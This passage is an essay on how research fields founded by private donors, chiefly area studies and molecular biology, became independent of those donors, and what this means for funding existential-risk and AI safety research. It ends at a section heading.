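# How research fields founded by donors become independent of them, and what this means for existential-risk and AI safety research

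## What it means for a field to depend on its founding donor

A donor-founded field is a research field whose first centres, posts, fellowships or journals owed their existence mainly to one or a few private donors who meant to create the field. The foundation or person whose money started it is its founding donor. Area studies, molecular biology, cognitive science, behavioral economics and bioethics all fit this definition to some degree. The practice is older than these fields, and the articles in the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Field-Building* collection trace it back to the 1910s, when the Rockefeller Foundation set out to change medical education from Baltimore to Beijing. Foundations change their priorities and individual donors die, so a field that lasts must eventually find other funding.

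Two young fields, existential-risk studies and AI safety research, have not yet become independent of their founding donors. Existential-risk studies is research on events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists its aims as identifying such risks, mapping their causes, understanding their ethics and devising ways to prevent them. AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, although *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that such a simple definition fits poorly with the way many of the field's researchers talk about their work. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded both fields. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* ranks it as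 the biggest funder of AI safety "by far".

### The tools, and whether they work

Donors usually begin by funding people, through workshops and fellowships. Workshops introduce researchers working on neighbouring problems to each other and let the donor find out which of them are worth backing. Fellowships pay students and recent PhDs who would otherwise join an older field. A centre gives these researchers colleagues and a director whose job includes raising more money. A professorship lets one of them stay permanently and train successors, and a new journal publishes work that editors in the older disciplines reject. A prize shows outsiders whose work the field admires, and may attract people who would never have applied for a grant.

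In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser examined what funders' spending had achieved in eight fields and movements. He concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that those methods often work. For academic fields, he listed workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and requests for proposals (public calls for research on a topic the funder has chosen). The cases varied widely in who paid (a few large foundations, many small donors, governments, companies), whether the donors followed a strategy of their own, and how much of the growth came from outside events that nobody had planned.

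In one of his cases, law and economics, the tools were used in sequence. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for seminars that taught economics to other law professors and to judges, and for fellowships that put economics students through law school. Sixteen of the 33 fellows found academic posts, and by 1990 about 40% of US federal judges had attended one of the seminars. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative grantmaker that had learned of the subject from Manne, then paid for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt pressure to keep up. In American geriatrics, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. It also helped its grantees get questions about old age onto medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason of their own to teach the subject.

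The failures on Muehlhauser's list are cryonics (freezing people in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (proposed tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom). Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this mattered, and the ideas may just not have been feasible.

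Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy, which was then planning to build up research on risks from advanced AI, and he chose his cases partly because they resembled that field as his employer saw it in mid-2016. He disclosed this, and also that only his study of bioethics went into any depth. His preference for well-documented cases probably adds a further bias, since historians seldom write about fields that failed early. His employer's interest matters most for the question he asked, which was how a funder can make a young field grow. That is different from whether the field can later do without the funder.

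Smaller but more direct evidence on that second matter comes from the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, which spent $13.5 million between 1997 and 2002 on centres and programmes that taught nonprofit management, most of them at universities. In *Assessing Philanthropic Impact*, Weber and Long (2021) examined what had become of the 19 American grantees some 20 years later. Eleven still ran programmes, three had stopped or cut back, and five had closed the unit that received the grant or turned it into something else. Interviewees thought a programme's survival depended on whether the university had committed its own money and staff posts. Programmes that one enthusiast had created, without ties to a department's mission, were at risk as soon as that person left. Long had worked at Kellogg until 2008, and the interviews covered only 11 of the 19 teams, so the account may well be too favourable.

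### Money, questions, careers and judgement

To say that a field "depends on its donor" can mean at least four things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The plainest form of dependence is financial. A field is financially independent if it would survive at roughly its present size after its largest funder left. Counting funders or calculating each one's share of the total (economists sum the squared shares into a Herfindahl index) gives a rough measure of this, but several funders can fail together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and of Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, are both heavily exposed to AI companies, in which case one crash could shrink both.

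A donor can also decide which questions researchers take up. *How to Influence a University Without Anyone Noticing* (Tan, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how this happens without any instruction, because a foundation announces what it will fund and scholars, though free to study anything else, can afford to study little else in a field with little other money. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving takes applications but usually finds its grants through its own research, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. This leaves much of the agenda to its staff. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) against treating grantees almost like subcontractors who fill slots in the funder's plan.

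A field can also depend on its donor for its researchers' careers. Young researchers compete for scarce places at each stage, and a modest grant at the right time can decide whether they get through. City Journal, a conservative magazine, traced one scholar whom the Mellon Foundation, a major humanities funder, had supported as an undergraduate, in graduate school, during the dissertation and in two postdoctoral posts, the second of which was meant to lead to a faculty job. Support like this can shape a career without anyone telling the scholar what to write. In AI safety, the training programme MATS started with a $250,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and now takes around 100 scholars per cohort. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, where many employers also depend on grants.

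The least visible kind of dependence concerns the power to judge work. In an established discipline, journal editors and anonymous referees decide what is good. In a new one the grant itself may be the best credential going: one of Weber and Long's interviewees recalled that doors opened for "a Kellogg grantee". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how many AI safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, and how its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people on the strength of existing members' trust. Working on the subject professionally is not enough. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which did not prevent the article from being a critical one.)

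Researchers are intellectually independent when they can choose their questions, publish their results and criticise the funder's assumptions without risk to their careers. This can differ greatly from financial independence, as a hypothetical institute that spends $3 million a year from three sources shows under two ways of dividing the cost among them.

| Source of income | Endowed version | Grant-funded version |
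|---|---|---|
| Return on capital that the university owns | $2.4 million | $0.3 million |
| Government grants | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Founding donor | $0.3 million | $2.4 million |
| Income left if the donor goes | $2.7 million (90%) | $0.6 million (20%) |

The endowed version is financially safe. But suppose the donor's $300,000 pays for all the junior fellowships, the donor's staff sit on the panel that awards them, and the donor also funds nearly every other organisation where a fellow might work next. A fellow who thinks the donor's main assumption is wrong then has a strong reason not to say so.

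In the grant-funded version, the researchers hold tenured posts in philosophy and computer science departments, which pay their salaries. A five-year grant from the donor, with no conditions about topics, pays for computing time, conferences and visiting speakers. The researchers publish in refereed journals that have no link to the donor. If the donor leaves, most of the institute disappears, but people there can disagree with the donor without fearing for their careers. This freedom is less secure than it looks, because the director will start thinking about renewal in the fourth year.

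### A fault or a stage?

Critics of donor dependence have their strongest evidence in the humanities. *How a few foundations shape academic culture* (Tan, 2026) calculates that US federal funding is 16 times private grants in science, engineering and medicine, but only equal to them in the humanities, arts and social sciences, where 25 foundations supply nearly 80% of the private funding whose purpose is on record. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) quoted at length an article that accuses Mellon of a "stranglehold" over humanities research and teaching. In existential-risk studies, Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach rests on moral views that few people share, among them that the size and technological richness of the far future outweigh almost everything else, and that this outlook seems to resonate with key funders. *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk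 Studies*, from CSER, the Cambridge centre in that field, found that some people had become unwilling to ask certain bodies for support, which interviewees feared might be limiting the field's growth and creativity.

It is hard to say how much of this the money caused. Tan concedes that funding may have followed the trend in the humanities as easily as started it. A foundation that looks for scholars who already share its views will end up with a field of people who agree with it, without changing anyone's mind. The harm in that case is that scholars who disagree do not get hired, and others in the field never hear their objections.

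The case for relying on a founding donor is that someone has to fund a field first, and private donors can take that early risk. Speakers in the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020), several of them heads of foundations, pointed out that government can spend far more on science than all philanthropies combined but finds some things hard to support, such as subjects that fall between agencies and new fields full of young researchers without a record. Adam Falk, president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, added that foundation boards often like risky projects only when success is certain, and warned against funding only ideas that mirror a philanthropist's own interests. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that AI safety organisations such as the nonprofit Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy,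 and that donors should build such expertise before governments are ready to regulate. His organisation also seems to want other funders in the field, since it published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

Almost any field with one early backer will look captured in its first ten years, and some such fields could not have begun any other way, so both sides can be right about that period. They disagree mainly about whether the dependence ends. It may last because other funders see that the first is already paying and stay away, or because the first comes to like being indispensable. But the founding donor's spending can also produce the people and results that persuade a government or a university to fund the field.

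### Four ways out

Government takeover of funding means that public agencies replace the founding donor as the main source of money. Agencies can give much more than the donor did, and panels of researchers often advise them on who should get the money. But agencies have their own missions, and their budgets change with politics.

Endowed chairs and tenure lines secure posts inside a university. An endowed chair is a professorship funded by the yearly return on invested capital, while a tenure line is a permanent post that the university commits to fund and refill. Tan notes that the most effective foundations avoid endowments and prefer grants of under five years, because a permanent gift hands control to the university. For the same reason, endowments appeal to researchers who want their field to be independent of its donor.

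In disciplinary absorption, an established discipline takes in the field's people and methods, and the discipline's departments then pay for them. Researchers gain ordinary careers and a much larger job market, but they may have to give up questions the discipline does not reward.

Independent journals and societies bring in little money, but they can change who judges the field's work. If editors and referees owe nothing to the donor, a grant stops being the main proof that someone's work is good.

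Apart from journals and societies, each of these routes replaces one payer with another. So for any field whose donor has left, we need to find out who paid next and what they wanted. Eric Drexler created the field of molecular nanotechnology, for example, and philanthropists largely kept it alive. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, Muehlhauser recounts, it mostly left Drexler out and backed more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Almost none of the public money went to Drexler's atom-by-atom machines. The Kellogg centres had a similar but milder problem. The foundation had wanted teaching that was useful to working charities, but large research universities gave tenure for academic research, and programmes for practitioners struggled there.

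## Area studies: from Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford to federal Title VI money

Scholars in area studies research and teach about one region of the world, such as the Middle East or Eastern Europe. They learn its languages and draw on disciplines including history, politics, economics and anthropology. The Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford foundations paid for the field's early university centres in the United States. Congress began to fund the field in 1958, and federal grants under a law known as Title VI became its main outside support. In September 2025 the US Department of Education cancelled the grants of all 228 Title VI grantees. Area studies therefore shows both how a government comes to take over a field's funding from foundations and what happens when it withdraws that funding.

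### Three foundations build a field

Few Americans studied Chinese or Japanese before the 1930s. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for language teaching through the American Council of Learned Societies, which represents humanities scholars. Just before the Second World War, a dozen institutions were using Rockefeller money to teach Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Turkish or Arabic, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The US Army then took over the textbooks and intensive courses to train specialists quickly. The Office of Strategic Services, the country's wartime intelligence agency, recruited scholars who knew the regions where America was fighting or would soon fight.

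In 1944, Rockefeller called a conference to discuss how this expertise could be used in peacetime. Its officers met representatives of the Carnegie Corporation, university scholars and "area men" who had worked in military training programmes. Two years later, the foundation paid for the Russian Institute at Columbia University. It then funded Slavic studies at Stanford, Far Eastern studies at the University of Washington and Near Eastern studies at Princeton. Between 1946 and 1954, Rockefeller spent over $8 million on area studies, separately from the natural science programme that helped to create molecular biology. Both Rockefeller and Carnegie preferred to build on the strongest existing university centres.

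The established disciplines resisted area studies as a new competitor. A more respectable objection, which some of the foundation's own officers shared, was that students might collect a jumble of facts about a country without mastering any discipline. Joseph Willits, who directed Rockefeller's social science division, feared that teaching without research would decline into "travelogue reporting". He and his colleagues looked for people who knew both a discipline and a region, which was then a rare combination. This choice may have mattered more for the field's survival than any single grant, because a historian who reads Russian can hold a post in a history department even if the university has no Russian institute.

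Ford, richer than the other two, joined them in the early 1950s. It first funded individuals, spending $35 million on fellowships over 25 years, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors. As the number of specialists grew, Ford also funded institutions, starting with $15 million in grants in 1960. In 1961 it allocated $21 million to programmes at Indiana, Michigan, Yale, Princeton and several other universities. The 1961 allocation alone was more than twice what Rockefeller had spent in nine years, before adjusting for inflation.

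### How Title VI works

The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Congress responded the next year with the National Defense Education Act, which funded the sciences and, under its Title VI, foreign languages and area studies. Congress later moved the language and area studies programmes into the Higher Education Act of 1965, the main federal law on universities, where they kept the name Title VI.

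The foundations kept funding area studies after the federal government began to. Ford made its large university grants after the 1958 act, and if its fellowships began in the early 1950s, they must have continued until the late 1970s. For about 20 years, the field had both a rich private funder and a public one. This overlap gave the centres time to learn how to win federal grants while they still had other money. It also let Congress fund centres that already had teachers, libraries and students. It is hard to tell how far the foundations' example persuaded Congress, because Sputnik would have been a good argument for language training anyway.

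By 2025 Title VI covered seven programmes, and the two largest together received about $60 million a year. One funds National Resource Centers, which are university centres that specialise in a world region or in international studies generally. The grants pay mostly for things that a department would not buy on its own. Stanford Global Studies, for example, announced that its Latin American centre would use a grant to work with San José State University on training schoolteachers. The other programme, Foreign Language and Area Studies fellowships, gives money to universities, which hold their own competitions to award it to students learning languages that few Americans study.

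Universities must compete for these grants again every four years, and some lose. When the University of Pennsylvania's Middle East centre lost its grant, the university's School of Arts and Sciences paid the running costs until the next round, according to the Middle East Forum's *Facing Loss of Federal Funding, UW Middle East Center's Future in Flux*. So a centre could survive for a while without Title VI money if its university was willing to support it.

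The grants were small by the standards of a research university. Magdó (2026) reports in *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* that 13 centres for Russian, East European and Eurasian studies lost a little over $3.3 million in centre grants when the department cancelled them, or about $250,000 each. That was enough to pay for a few staff and a programme of events, but not for a faculty. The universities employed the professors, and had good reason to, because an applicant needed broad and deep teaching in less common languages to be eligible for a grant and have a chance of winning it. Magdó, who helps to run the University of Pittsburgh's centre in this field, argues that the competitions led universities to spend on professors, new courses, research travel and experienced administrators. She has an interest in saying so, but the later losses fit her account.

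### Committees, societies and departments

For the first two decades after the war, the field's leaders also depended on the foundations for their authority. In *Field Notes*, the historian Zachary Lockman traces this in Middle East studies through the records of one committee. The Social Science Research Council, which distributed foundation money to social scientists, set up the committee in 1951, and the American Council of Learned Societies became a joint sponsor in 1959. Its members, mostly senior scholars, were responsible for coordinating the centres, filling gaps in language teaching and libraries, and giving the field a research agenda. The foundations paid for this work and oversaw it.

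They managed the practical part fairly well but had much more trouble with the research agenda. Lockman found that from the start many members thought their field was isolated and backward. They envied the social sciences, which seemed to be making great theoretical advances, though some of these later turned out to be dead ends. Lockman served on the committee from 1991 to 1995, near its end, and remembered the senior members worrying about the same thing.

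Scholars in the field founded the Middle East Studies Association in 1966. It soon became the field's leading organisation, although the committee still saw planning research as its own task. Such an association gives a field a meeting place and a public voice that do not depend on one foundation's choice of members. But according to *The Decline and Fall of Area Studies*, an essay in the newsletter Foreign Exchanges by a scholar of Islam in West Africa, such associations can offer only a tiny fraction of the research funding that the federal government gave.

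The same essay describes how political science came to reward general theories and statistical models, while its leading journals lost interest in detailed knowledge of particular places. The Social Science Research Council, which had paid for the essayist's fieldwork in Nigeria, has since almost entirely left area studies. Political science, at least, only partly absorbed the field. Departments hired people who knew a region, but these specialists' careers depended more and more on other things. That made the field's own centres and fellowships, which Title VI paid for, more important to it.

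### Whom did the field serve?

Historians have long argued about what the founders of area studies wanted. Some, notably Bruce Cumings, a historian of Korea, stress the field's ties to the American security state. In their view, area studies grew out of the Cold War, and its main purpose was to supply the government with useful knowledge and trained people.

What the founders themselves wrote and said is good evidence for this. Charles Fahs of the Rockefeller Foundation explained in 1954 that the programmes had to combine "cultural enrichment" with the country's capacity for sound foreign policy. Their graduate courses aimed to produce the analysts and diplomats the government wanted. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, was blunter in a lecture in the 1963–64 academic year. He said that the first great centre of area studies had been the Office of Strategic Services, and that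 he hoped universities with area programmes would always remain closely connected with the government's information-gathering agencies.

Lockman accepts some truth in this but thinks it simplistic to treat the field as essentially a product or servant of the security state. His main argument is that the humanities scholars who wanted Americans to study the non-Western world were at work in the late 1920s, long before the Cold War, and that foundations were funding centres years before the federal government did. They hoped for a new kind of knowledge that would cross disciplines, as well as for something useful to officials. Each regional field also had its own history. Lockman also doubts that scholars of the Middle East had much influence on policy.

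The dates show that the government did not create area studies by itself. They are weaker evidence about the field's purposes, because a private foundation can share a government's aims. Bundy was president of Ford from 1966 to 1979, and had considerable power over the fields he had praised for their closeness to government. Lockman's evidence is also limited, because he studied how people built institutions and spent little time on the content of the scholarship or how officials used it, where the strongest evidence for Cumings's side would be. What holds for Middle East studies may also hold less well for Russian studies, where officials had a more pressing reason to want experts.

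The later careers of fellowship holders complicate both readings. Osamah Khalil of Syracuse University has pointed out that the federal fellowships never obliged anyone to work for the government afterwards, and that most recipients did not. During the Vietnam War, he added, some officials began to feel they were paying for campus radicals. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) reprints his remarks from an Inside Higher Ed article. The essayist in Foreign Exchanges held one of the fellowships and later spent a year working on Nigeria at the State Department, where no senior official showed any interest in his views. His experience is only one case, but it is consistent with Lockman's doubts about influence.

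For a long time, the field was fairly independent intellectually. Its scholars used money that Congress had voted for national security to criticise American foreign policy, often without losing their careers. Politicians did notice the criticism. The law requires each applicant for a centre grant to explain how its activities will reflect "diverse perspectives" and generate debate, which lets officials take an interest in what a centre teaches. Nathan Brown (2014), a political scientist whose doctoral studies Title VI had funded, described political attacks on the programme's Middle East funding as a ritual that recurred every four years and rarely achieved much, which was a fair summary of the record up to then.

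### The cancellation of 2025

In spring 2025, before the money stopped, the Department of Education disbanded the office that ran its international programmes. Seven people there had administered Title VI, and the department gave the work to four staff elsewhere who already had full workloads. In May it cancelled a competition for Fulbright-Hays grants, a related scheme for research and study abroad. In June the president's budget proposed no money for Title VI or Fulbright-Hays.

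On 10 September the U.S. Department of Education sent every Title VI grantee the same letter, titled *Notice of Non-Continuation of Grant Award* (2025). It relied on a regulation under which a multi-year grant continues only if the department finds that continuing it is in the best interest of the federal government. The department had decided that international and foreign language education was not a priority of the administration, and that the grants did "not advance American interests or values". The letter gave no evidence that any grantee had done poor work or broken a rule.

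The department could move the money because Congress had not stated how much each of these programmes must receive in the 2025 fiscal year. It had carried the previous year's spending forward in a single resolution, which the department treated as permission to choose among the programmes. The department put the $86 million into a one-time payment to historically Black colleges and universities, according to *Funding for International Education Terminated*, an update from the National Association of Independent Colleges and Universities. How Congress words a budget matters to a young field that hopes for public money, as AI safety research does, because an appropriation that names a programme and a sum is much harder to redirect.

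Grantees learned from the same letter that they had seven days to ask for reconsideration and that their money had already gone elsewhere. The Council of National Resource Centers surveyed 124 grantees in the two largest programmes, and 90 per cent replied. Eighty centres and programmes confirmed that they had appealed individually, most of them with performance data from reports the department already held. By 30 September the department had rejected all the appeals in identical terms. Magdó, who sits on the council's board, thinks the appeals were still worth making because they left a record that could support a later restoration.

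In a letter of 29 September, the Coalition for International Education (2025) asked the department to restore the $85,664,000 that Congress had intended for Title VI and Fulbright-Hays. More than two dozen organisations signed, among them the Middle East, African, Latin American and Slavic studies associations, the American Historical Association and the American Political Science Association. They argued that states, endowments, foundations and universities could not maintain a steady supply of experts in rare languages by themselves. The department did not reverse its decision, but the broad support may have helped in Congress, where both parties voted in January 2026 to fund the programmes again.

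### Restored, redesigned and threatened again

Congress appropriated $80.6 million for 2026, slightly less than before, and this time added conditions. The department had to keep enough staff to run the grants and report every two weeks on how it was administering them, including whether independent peer review remained sound. Congress could not restore the lost year, and it let the department choose which of the seven programmes to run.

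The department used that freedom in June 2026, when it and the State Department announced a new competition in place of the usual Title VI one, as NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants* reported. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need (CAANN) Program* (2026), the department had $70 million for the competition and expected to make about 50 awards, each worth up to $1.4 million over four years. Fifty awards of that size would use the whole sum, so one year's appropriation would support the winners for four years at about $350,000 a year each. The two main programmes had supported 124 grantees on roughly $60 million every year.

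Specialists in each region would still score and rank the applications, but the department reserved the right to depart from their ranking where a proposal did not fit the programme's purpose, executive orders or the administration's priorities. On top of a maximum of 125 points, applicants could earn 10 for an endorsement from a state governor or education chief, and up to 10 for bringing AI tools into classrooms. Panels can still recognise good scholarship under these rules, but their judgement is less decisive than it would be at a journal, and applicants have a reason to guess what the administration wants. Universities had 25 days to apply after the competition opened (Blake, 2026, *How Trump’s Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed*).

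On 25 September the White House moved to cancel $70 million of the international education money, as part of an $810 million package, through a "pocket rescission". A president may freeze funds for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel them, and if the request arrives just before the fiscal year ends, the money expires before Congress has acted. *White House Tries to Cancel Millions for International Ed Programs* (Knott, 2026) reports that the White House complained of "wasteful and divisive projects" and singled out doctoral dissertations on queer and trans communities abroad. The $70 million matches the budget of the new competition, so the White House seems to have tried to cancel a programme that its own departments had designed three months earlier.

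Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, called the move a clear violation of the law. Four days after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the administration must spend the money (News From The States, *Congressional watchdog says Trump administration can’t defy lawmakers to revoke $810M*, 2026). Seven states sued the next day. In a separate case, a judge paused the deadline for some housing grants in the same package (Roll Call, *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback*, 2026). On 8 October, *Trump targets $70m in international education funding as opposition grows* (Nair, 2026) reported that university groups were urging Congress to reverse the cuts.

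Title VI thus had the backing of majorities in both chambers, a senior Republican senator and the government's own auditor, yet its supporters still could not count on the money reaching universities. A foundation that leaves a field usually does not come back, but since 2025 the centres have had to plan for a government that might restore their funding under different rules or cancel it again.

### What the universities kept

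The cuts affected fellowships most directly. About 1,900 students lost more than $30 million in funding to study over 100 languages, or around $16,000 each. Doctoral students were affected most, because many need an advanced command of the language to do their research. Centres had already chosen fellows for 2025–26 and sent them tentative letters. Many centres used money left over from earlier years and emergency help from their universities to pay at least some of these fellows. Fewer people studied foreign languages at Michigan State University that autumn, which *Trump administration cuts diminish foreign language education at MSU* (The State News, 2025) attributed to the cuts.

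Staff on grant-funded or temporary contracts were affected next. Some of the people who ran the fellowships or worked with schools received notice for spring 2026. Universities froze or ended some language-teaching posts outside the tenure system, and some centres had no operating budget for the year. Magdó considers Azeri, Russian, Ukrainian and the Baltic languages among the most at risk. The University of Michigan lost about $3.4 million, the University of Washington $2.5 million and the University of Kansas $2 million. Small centres could lose a much larger share of their funding. The Canadian-American studies centre at Western Washington University reportedly lost 70% of its budget.

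Magdó's list of losses includes no tenured professors. Tenure lines were the part of the field that universities had taken over completely, and a federal letter could not cancel them. The professors also kept their departments, libraries and societies. But a professor of Central Asian history whose university no longer teaches Uzbek will struggle to train a successor, so tenure may protect the field less well in the next generation than in this one. Departments can also shrink. The University of Texas at Austin merged several language departments, including Slavic and Eurasian studies, though it is unclear how much the loss of Title VI money contributed.

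The centres fall between the professors and the fellowships, and whether they survive has depended on each university's willingness to pay. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had six, and only four other universities with these grants had at least as many. It put in its own money after the cut, but around the turn of the year it announced that it would close all six. Students, schools, prisons and foreign partners sent its leaders more than 400 pages of letters, and the university backed down. By March 2026 it was planning to consolidate the centres instead, according to the Daily Tar Heel's *Federal funding may return too late for UNC’s soon-to-be consolidated area studies* (2026).

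Other universities have promised to keep their centres intact. Lockman told Inside Higher Ed that many administrators would hesitate to do that, because they are short of money and do not want to be seen funding people whom the Department of Education regards as enemies. If he is right, losing the federal grant also makes the university's own money harder to get, which is the reverse of how Title VI had worked for decades. Some Midwestern universities are trying to share the cost of doctoral training in Central Asian studies through their consortium, the Big Ten Academic Alliance. Several centres are also looking for foundations and private donors to replace the lost money.

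## Molecular biology: from the Rockefeller Foundation to federal science agencies

Molecular biologists study life through the molecules inside cells, such as proteins and DNA. By 1944, when the Rockefeller Foundation convened its conference on area studies, its natural sciences division had spent a decade paying physicists and chemists to work on biological problems. Warren Weaver, the division's director, named the new field in 1938. The foundation began to leave the field in 1951, as governments were starting to fund it on a much larger scale, and molecular biology has not relied on a single private funder since.

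### Weaver's programme

In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments and let them decide what to study. One board gave $12.2 million to the natural sciences in the United States but reserved only 1.1% of it for research. In *The Management of Science*, the historian Robert Kohler (1976) attributes this caution to the trustees' fear of being accused of dictating to scientists. But by the middle of the decade the universities had grown so much that a foundation with a fixed endowment could no longer influence all of academic science this way and had to concentrate on part of it.

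Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, took charge of the division in 1932. He wanted to apply the tools of the physical sciences "to the problems of living matter" (Rockefeller Foundation, *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation*). Many biologists already hoped to do the same. Geneticists, for example, were predicting that the next big advance would be a chemical explanation of the gene. Kohler thinks Weaver's lack of training in biology helped, because Weaver thought about large problems and paid little attention to which discipline they belonged to. Weaver's first plan also covered psychology and the earth sciences, but the foundation's president, Max Mason, cut it back, and the trustees soon ended what little remained of the earth sciences program.

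Rockefeller spent much of the money on new instruments and on people who could use them. It paid for The Svedberg's work in Sweden with the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution fast enough to separate large molecules, and for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. In X-ray crystallography, researchers work out the positions of atoms in a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays. Researchers can also follow a substance through a living body using isotopes, which are heavier or radioactive versions of common atoms. Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh shared a grant to use radioactive isotopes in physiology.

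Weaver usually gave project grants of about $6,700 a year for three years, often for a biologist and a physicist or chemist to work together. The university paid the overheads. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. He had also wanted to make larger grants to institutions, but the Depression had cut the foundation's income. Kohler argues that this shortage helped the programme because Weaver had to drop everything that did not serve its main theme. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, estimates that molecular biology received about 80% of the division's budget for some two decades.

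The foundation also paid promising researchers to spend months or years in a laboratory abroad. It awarded about 9,500 such fellowships in all fields between 1915 and 1970, according to Tournès's *The Rockefeller Foundation and the International Funding of Science (1920s-1950s)* (2022).

Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected to Weaver's approach. His institute was a separate laboratory whose department heads chose their own problems. When the trustees reviewed the foundation's work in 1934, he told them that a plan like Weaver's would tempt scientists into subjects because of the grants. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review, recognized this danger and wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. But he thought the foundation had settled the argument in 1928, when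 it decided to fund planned research in universities, and he asked only for more care in choosing projects. Two years after the review, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had paid for more research without changing its character.

### Linus Pauling's group at Caltech

Weaver named the chemist Linus Pauling as one of the people whose work the programme had really changed. The foundation had already given Pauling, who was at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a grant in about 1930, when Mason was backing the use of X-rays in chemistry and hoped that biology might benefit later. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver and his staff then looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological questions. Caltech received one of the programme's major grants.

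In 1938 (date from History of Information) the foundation gave Pauling grants to study the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1949 his group showed that people with sickle-cell anaemia have an abnormal form of haemoglobin. Sickle-cell anaemia was the first disease traced to a faulty molecule. Two years later Pauling and his colleagues worked out the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954. Both discoveries came more than a decade after the haemoglobin grants, and few funders would have waited that long. But Pauling already had a university post and a reputation, so the grants mainly enabled him to change subject.

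Caltech also trained visitors. Jacques Monod, a French biologist, spent 1936 there on a Rockefeller fellowship. He and François Jacob later explained how bacteria switch genes on and off, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1965. Tournès credits Monod and other former fellows with putting molecular biology on the French government's scientific agenda, partly on Caltech's model. In France at least, the fellowships had trained some of the people who later persuaded the state to fund the field.

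### The handover, from 1945 to 1959

CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* illustrates how small federal support once was. In 1902 Rockefeller money for medical research came to more than $1 million, whereas in 1904 Congress gave $50,000 to the Hygienic Laboratory, which grew into the National Institutes of Health (NIH). (CSPO credits the 1902 money to the Rockefeller Foundation but presumably means the Rockefeller Institute, since the Foundation did not exist until 1913.) By 2007 all American foundations together supplied just over 4% of the country's spending on biomedical research.

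Most of this reversal happened after 1945. During the war, the government had paid university scientists to work on military problems. When the war ended, the NIH took over many of the unfinished medical contracts and expanded its grants to universities. In 1950, Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support basic research in all the sciences.

In Britain, government funding came at about the same time. Max Perutz was using X-rays to study haemoglobin in the physics laboratory at Cambridge, and Rockefeller was his group's main early funder. Its grants paid for assistants and X-ray equipment, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. In 1947 the government's Medical Research Council set up a unit for the group. *Deep Reads*, a guide to books on molecular genetics, cites the historian Soraya de Chadarevian's finding that the subject's growth was integral to Britain's postwar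 reconstruction. Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA in the same physics laboratory in 1953.

Two years before that, Weaver had presented a plan to move Rockefeller's money out of molecular biology. He turned to agriculture, where the foundation's work on new crop varieties led to the large rise in harvests known as the Green Revolution. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls him the architect of the exit. CSPO adds that federal money had displaced the foundation's against his "advice and fervent desire". Both can be true, as he may have disliked the government's dominance and still decided that his own budget would do more good elsewhere. In *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, Pnina Abir-Am (2010) argues that the foundation had enjoyed "solitary splendor" between the wars, failed to adapt to government science after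 1945, and eventually opted out.

The Rockefeller Foundation withdrew slowly, supporting European laboratories until the mid-1950s and science in France until the early 1960s, so for several years many researchers could apply to both old and new funders. Ford's money and Title VI overlapped similarly in area studies. Weaver reached retirement age in 1959 and immediately became vice-president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, according to his National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024).

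Rockefeller returned to one area of molecular biology in 1984, when its trustees approved a programme on the genetics of rice, a crop for which nobody had yet made a DNA map. Researchers had made one by 1988. More than 700 scientists from about 30 countries took part before the programme closed in 2000. This time the foundation approached national agencies early about taking over the work.

### Why public money lasted

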